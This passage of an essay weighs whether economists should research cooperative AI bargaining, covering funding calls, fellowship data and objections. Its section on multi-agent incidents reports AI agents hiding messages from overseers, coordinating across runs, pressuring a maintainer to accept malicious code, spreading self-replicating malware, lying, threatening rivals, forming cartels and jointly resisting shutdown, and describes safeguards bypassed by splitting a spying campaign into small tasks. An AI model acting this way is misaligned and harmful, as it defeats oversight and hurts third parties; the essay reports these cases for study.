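| UK AI Security Institute: Alignment Project | Alignment research | – | £50,000 to £1 million per project | Over 60 projects | Closed; similar round unlikely in 2026 |

Of these, only the PhD fellowship and the affiliates programme are open in early December 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Work with us* page also lists the CLR Fund, which accepts applications all year from individuals and organisations working to reduce s-risks. PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, runs a similar Cape Town fellowship from November 2026 to February 2027, but applications closed in July.

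CAIF's PhD fellowship is now less useful to students who need help with living costs. In the 2026 round, the highest-ranked applicants could receive up to $40,000 a year towards those costs for up to three years. For 2027, CAIF offers no living stipend or tuition. It accepts students from any department and those with funding from elsewhere, so the fellowship now best suits someone who already has a funded PhD place. An economics student with such a place could try cooperative AI without leaving economics, which is a much smaller commitment than starting a second doctorate.

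The $10 million call is the best guide to what large funders want from a game theorist. Its funders invite work on mechanism design, on what information to reveal to which agents, and on credible commitments, including Tennenholtz's idea of delegating to programs whose code others can check. They exclude classical settings, such as repeated matrix games and simple auctions, unless applicants have a credible method for extending results to realistic AI agents that use language, tools and memory. They also exclude purely conceptual work that has neither a technical element nor a plausible path to technical use.

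Proposals that only apply standard mechanisms to AI agents are also out of scope, because mechanisms that work for people can fail for AI agents. Suppose that, under a reputation system, an honest seller earns 10 per sale, while a seller who cheats earns 50 once and then loses all future sales. A person with a long career ahead should stay honest. But if the owner of an AI seller can delete it and launch a copy under a new name for 5, and buyers trust newcomers, cheating earns 45 per sale. Reputation then keeps sellers honest only if a new identity costs more than 40.

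Economists have a head start on this problem because Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed cheap pseudonyms in online markets in 2001. To get funding, though, they would have to address what is new about AI agents, such as copying and the speed at which they interact. The funders accept teams, so an economist need not do the engineering. But they also assess whether a team has the relevant technical expertise, so economists alone would have a weaker application.

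The awards should show how many economists succeeded. The funders planned to announce them in autumn 2026, and the Cooperative AI Foundation had posted no announcement on its blog by 9 September.

### Who the organisations chose

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) chose 16 PhD fellows from 177 applications for 2025 (*Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2025) and 14 from 240 for 2026 (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026). The success rate fell from 9% to 6%.

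Two of the 30 fellows mention a background in economics in their biographies. Julia Karbing studied economics and philosophy before starting a PhD in machine learning at Oxford, and Jennifer Za Nzambi has a background in computer science and economics. A third fellow, the statistics student Annie Ulichney, draws on economics in her research. None of the fellows reports being in an economics PhD programme. Most who name the field of their doctorate are in computer science or machine learning.

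Game theory itself is much better represented. Ten fellows mention game theory or social choice, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. A few of these mentions are slight, such as a course taken years ago or a side interest. Two more fellows, Mark Bedaywi and Michelle Si, have worked where economics and computer science meet. At least ten of the 30 mention reinforcement learning, including some of the game theorists. For example, Emanuel Tewolde works on both game theory and reinforcement learning at Carnegie Mellon University under Vincent Conitzer.

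Most people with the game theory CAIF wants learned it or use it alongside computer science. This weakens the case that economists bring something the field can't get elsewhere. An economist applying to CAIF competes with people who can both prove theorems about games and train the agents that play them.

These numbers can't show whether CAIF turns economists away, because it hasn't published the make-up of its applicant pool. The two rounds drew 417 applications, and about 7% succeeded. Two successes would be a rate of 14% if 14 of the applications had come from people with a background in economics, but only about 3% if 60 had. The biographies are also short, and some fellows may have left out an economics degree.

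CLR's recent choices point the same way, though again it is unclear who applied. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported that its 2026 summer fellows all worked on language models, except for one on SPIs and one on s-risk strategy. These choices also affect hiring, because most of the researchers CLR hired over four years had been fellows first, according to its *Summer Research Fellowship* page. CLR has since tried to widen the theoretical route by announcing an SPI course, partly to test candidates' fit for research posts it planned to fill.

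Karbing's career shows one way in for an economist. She was a summer fellow at CLR, then split her time between community building and independent study, with a grant from the CLR Fund. By January 2025 she was in the first year of her machine-learning PhD, working on security and deception among AI agents. She kept an interest in economics but retrained to do the research. CLR features her on a page that advertises the fellowship, so her case doesn't show how often this route works.

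Nathaniel Sauerberg has stayed closer to theory. He earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science, and has since been a summer fellow at CLR, a MATS scholar and a visitor at Conitzer's lab. He became one of CAIF's first PhD fellows while studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. He wrote the 2025 paper on promises that others can verify afterwards with Oesterheld, and in 2026 he mentored CLR's only SPI fellow.

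Sauerberg and three others won the prize for best project at CAIF's 2026 summer school with a proposal about bargaining between two parties who lack some of the relevant information. They asked whether changing what each party knows could produce an SPI, a question information economists are well equipped to answer. One teammate, Matīss Apinis, tests how language models reason about decision theory, and another, Akash Agrawal, has worked on reinforcement learning and social choice.

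## Why do some people doubt that this work should come first?

### Could aligned AI systems solve bargaining themselves?

People who want to prevent conflict between AI systems could work on alignment instead, because solving it might largely solve cooperation too. The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy thought this plausible in a 2021 online debate, though she wanted more research on the question. She argued that once each AI system is aligned with its own user, users can ask their systems to design more cooperative ones. Even an uncooperative system, she wrote, has a reason to make itself cooperative if it sees a small chance that its rivals will do the same.

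Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made a milder version of the argument. He suggested that aligned systems could help people negotiate and draft agreements, but said he wasn't taking a strong stand for relying on alignment alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk says he later gave significant input on the 2026 agenda for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), though contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 10% if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. He was more optimistic that ordinary governance would handle the remaining problems.

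One serious objection is that this work may add little whether or not alignment succeeds. If alignment succeeds, AI systems that are better at mathematics than people will have good reason to avoid wars that destroy what their owners want. If it fails, they may ignore whatever people have learned about bargaining.

The main reply is that AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect a rival or design a more transparent successor, as Clifton argues in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* Even a system that could build such a successor might not take the time while rivals were gaining ground. For example, if rivals commit to incompatible demands in 2030 and work out how to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) only in 2031, it may be too late for SPIs to help.

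The Center on Long-Term Risk has also argued that developers are better placed to solve the problem than later, more far-sighted AI systems. Its *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* explains that developers could build separate but compatible systems or a single joint one.

The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that AI systems will probably use SPIs without outside help, which limits what its research can achieve. If the chance that they would do so were 90%, a programme that fixed a fifth of the remaining cases would reduce the chance of failure from 10% to 8%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how destructive the conflicts would be and what the same researchers could achieve by working on alignment instead.

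Some work on conflict could help even if alignment fails. Suppose an action lowers an AI system's score by 1 point and its rival's by 3. Training that rewards the system's own score discourages the action, but training that rewards its lead over the rival encourages it, because the lead grows by 2. Clifton warns that rewarding the lead could select for spite. Developers could avoid such training without knowing exactly which goals their systems would otherwise learn.

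CLR also wants to test whether current models would rule out SPIs. It plans to give models negotiations in which an SPI is clearly advisable and see whether they suggest one or endorse an irreversible commitment instead. It will also check whether models can recognise an SPI from its definition, reason correctly about the other side's incentives, admit when experts disagree and look for relevant information before a high-stakes decision. The tests should start with chats, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then to simulated worlds such as a variant of the board game Diplomacy.

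*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow and next steps based on early trials. CLR has also shared a preliminary example, but no systematic results appear to be public. CLR thinks clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it is unsure how much researchers can learn about future models from current ones. The claim that skill at new kinds of bargaining won't come with general capability therefore remains mostly a conjecture.

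The timing argument supports research on early, irreversible commitments much more than it supports bargaining theory in general. Clifton and his co-authors took a similar view in 2022, when they advised giving low priority to questions that people could leave to aligned AI assistants. They conceded that alignment research might still be the better way to reduce conflict, and asked for only part of the field's effort.

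### Does the theory describe real AI systems?

Vojta Kovařík, who has published a critique of surrogate goals, wrote in response to CLR's agenda that he had thought about SPIs a lot but had always ended up doing other research because he couldn't find good enough ways to make progress. He asked for a list of concrete scenarios in which SPIs should help. DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios matter but wasn't sure what Kovařík had in mind.

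The difficulty extends beyond SPIs. Textbook game theory assumes that players have fixed preferences and know which options are available, but a language model may have no stable preferences across conversations and starts work without a table of payoffs.

Real AI agents have nonetheless begun to affect one another in dangerous ways. Anderson (2026) reviews three cases for the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In one, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used filenames in an internal system as a hidden message board for sharing ways to break in. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it.

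In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. The model also pressured a volunteer maintainer of open-source software to accept malicious code. In another case, a hacking group got past Claude's safeguards by having it divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and give them to other copies of itself.

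These cases show why testing agents one at a time can miss a danger, but they give little support to bargaining theory. None of them was a dispute between rivals that an SPI could have settled. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment that comes closer to the theory. Anthropic gave several Claude agents in a shared codebase slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents often tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. This looks like a bargaining failure, though it is unclear whether the agents would have preferred any compromise to conflict.

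Claude also lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Economists know a lot about cartels, but in this case Anthropic traced the behaviour to particular kinds of training. The behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without them.

Theory has had some success with the more general question of whether a group of safe agents is itself safe. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept human correction can resist it as a group. This could happen if, for example, two agents each shut down when told to but also restart the other whenever it has stopped. An operator who shut them down one at a time would never stop both.

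Demand for ways to measure such problems is also growing. Apart from some basic tests of Claude Opus 5, Anderson knew of only one multi-agent evaluation in the safety reports that developers publish with new models. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), commissioned by the Australian government, provides a framework for organisations whose agents deal with one another. An economist who can design experiments could help here. The case for SPIs is weaker because CLR's historical precedents, such as single combat between champions, don't yet provide the realistic AI scenarios Kovařík requested.

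### Could better cooperation make things worse?

Supporters of cooperative AI raise this objection themselves. The Cooperative AI Foundation teaches it in its introductory course, and Hammond and colleagues warned in the foundation's 2025 survey that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single agent has.

The Hugging Face attack suggests how this could happen. Developers train some agents to work under a coordinating agent, and OpenAI believes this training was an important reason its agents deferred to one another. Training that improved the agents' teamwork may therefore also have made them more likely to help one another do harm.

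Training agents to resist exploitation by other agents has its own dangers. Anthropic trained Claude this way and considers that training part of the reason Claude later began forming cartels and threatening rivals. Anderson adds that using another AI system to penalise such behaviour may teach agents to hide it if it still earns high rewards.

Making commitments more credible can also do harm. Suppose A could threaten to destroy something worth 50 to B unless B pays 20, and carrying out the threat would cost A 10. If there is a 20% chance that A would follow through, B expects to lose only 10 by refusing, so B would refuse and A has no reason to make the threat. If a new way of committing raises the chance to 60%, B expects to lose 30 by refusing, so B pays.

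A might now threaten 100 such targets. If ten refuse on principle, A will carry out six threats on average, and the two sides will lose a combined 60 from each one. Before the improvement, A would have made no threats. Clifton warns of this possibility and concludes that making commitments more credible might not reduce the losses from conflict.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) replies that safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are safer than most ways of reducing conflict. If each side makes the same demands as before, an SPI doesn't make either side more aggressive or easier to exploit. But moral hazard can change those demands. CLR also admits that trying to stop models from ruling out SPIs could have large, harmful side effects, such as delaying commitments that would have supported SPIs. It therefore focuses on clear mistakes in reasoning and doesn't try to change how models bargain in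 general.

Defensive research carries less of this risk because it can protect people without making agents better at working together. For example, suppose a misleading web page makes an agent misbehave one time in 100, and a monitor misses bad behaviour one time in ten. If the two failures are independent, harm gets through once in 1,000 visits. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and fails whenever the agent does, harm gets through once in 100. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from a different family.

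The risk that this work could backfire is a good reason to prefer some projects over others, but not to avoid the field. Developers are already training agents to work together and compete, and will probably continue whether or not safety researchers study the results.

### Could economists do more good elsewhere?

Economists are well suited to work on several other AI risks. For example, if AI replaces most workers, governments may come to depend on AI companies for revenue, as some now depend on oil. Workers would then have less power to demand a say in politics. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a broader danger, in which the economy, culture and the state come to rely less on people, who gradually lose influence over them. Economists can draw on large literatures on market concentration and democratic institutions.

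Andrew Critch, who helped set out the open problems on programs that read each other's code, provides some support for putting other research first. In 2020 he scored research areas from 0 to 10 by how much they would help prevent AI from causing harm at least as bad as human extinction.

| Research area | Score | Critch's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | It helps people hold technology companies to account |
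| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | AI may move too fast for people to govern it unaided |
| Agent foundations (the theory of rational agents) | 3 | People could also use the results to do harm |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | It mainly helps companies deploy fleets of AI agents |
| Preference learning | 1 | Companies already have strong reasons to do it |

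Critch thought the field paid too much attention to aligning single systems, so he was not dismissing problems that involve many agents. But an economist who accepted his scores would work on social choice rather than on training groups of agents. His low score for multi-agent learning may be out of date, since companies now deploy large groups of agents anyway and someone has to find out how they behave.

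Christiano, who disagreed with parts of the ranking, thought it more important to improve institutions directly and to make AI better at tasks that help guide society. He doubted that computer scientists were the best people for either job. His view strengthens the case for economists to work on AI, but in areas other than cooperative AI.

One reply is that the loss of human influence may itself be a bargaining failure. In 2021, Critch imagined companies that let AI systems make decisions faster than their boards could follow. Every board wants all the companies to slow down, but none dares to do so alone. Christiano answered that serving human values should put a company at very little disadvantage, so companies that did so could survive. Critch agreed about the long run but thought the disadvantage could be much larger early on.

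The size of that cost matters a lot. Suppose fully automated companies grow by 10% a year. After 50 years, a company that grows by 9.9% a year because it spends a little on people would still be 96% as large as its rivals, while one that grows by only 5% because it waits for human approval would be about 10% as large. Economists could help estimate which case is more realistic, and they would need little of the theory of SPIs to do so.

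The Center on Long-Term Risk's other reply is that very few people work on SPIs. But other topics are neglected too. Economists, for example, have rarely studied how market concentration in AI might turn into political power. When the Center announced its SPI course, it also reported broad support for this work among people who have thought a lot about conflict risks, though many of them probably took up the subject because they already considered it important.

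This objection is harder to answer than the others. CLR's case is strongest for people who give special weight to preventing extreme suffering. For an economist who doesn't, the replies don't show that work on AI bargaining should take priority over work on concentration of power.

### Will AI take over the theory?

An economist who spends two years learning to prove theorems about AI bargaining may find that an AI model can prove them faster and more cheaply. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the counterexample, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the proof, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 article in Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

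The best reply is that the work involves more than proving theorems. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, the alignment researcher David Africa (2026) predicted that AI would first take over well-specified experiments and proofs whose strategy is already clear. He expected people to stay better for longer at turning vague worries into precise questions and judging which questions matter. One of his examples is turning an idea from mechanism design into a concrete property of a method for overseeing AI, which is close to what an economist might contribute.

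If AI speeds up proofs, it could change which theorists are most useful. Suppose one researcher needs two months to find the right model and six to prove a result, while another needs five months for the model and one for the proof. The second finishes sooner, in six months instead of eight. If AI cuts the time for each proof to a few days, the first researcher needs about two months and the second about five.

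When Africa wrote in March 2026, AI was already improving quickly at mathematics. The best model scored 37.5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, up from about 10% a few months earlier. Africa tentatively expected automation of well-defined theoretical work to lag behind automation of machine-learning experiments by roughly six to twelve months. The invariant subspace result doesn't undermine his argument about choosing questions, because that problem was already stated exactly, while nobody has yet stated exactly what an AI system should demand from a rival that might refuse an SPI.

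Still, Africa's forecast of no sudden change in this kind of work covered only 18 months, to about September 2027. He admitted that he had little quantitative evidence, and thought AI might be able to acquire good research judgment through better reasoning and search.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is preparing for that possibility. In its April 2026 agenda, it reported that models helped with some tasks but were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material. CLR is building a benchmark to test whether models can find confused uses of a concept, separate important objections from superficial ones, repair faulty claims and prove results. It also plans to collect arguments that look convincing but contain subtle flaws, because these are hard to check quickly.

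For now, this leaves work for people who can tell when a correct proof rests on the wrong assumptions. CLR plans to keep the benchmark in-house by default, partly because developers could use it to improve models' general reasoning. Outsiders may therefore be slow to learn when AI can do this work too.
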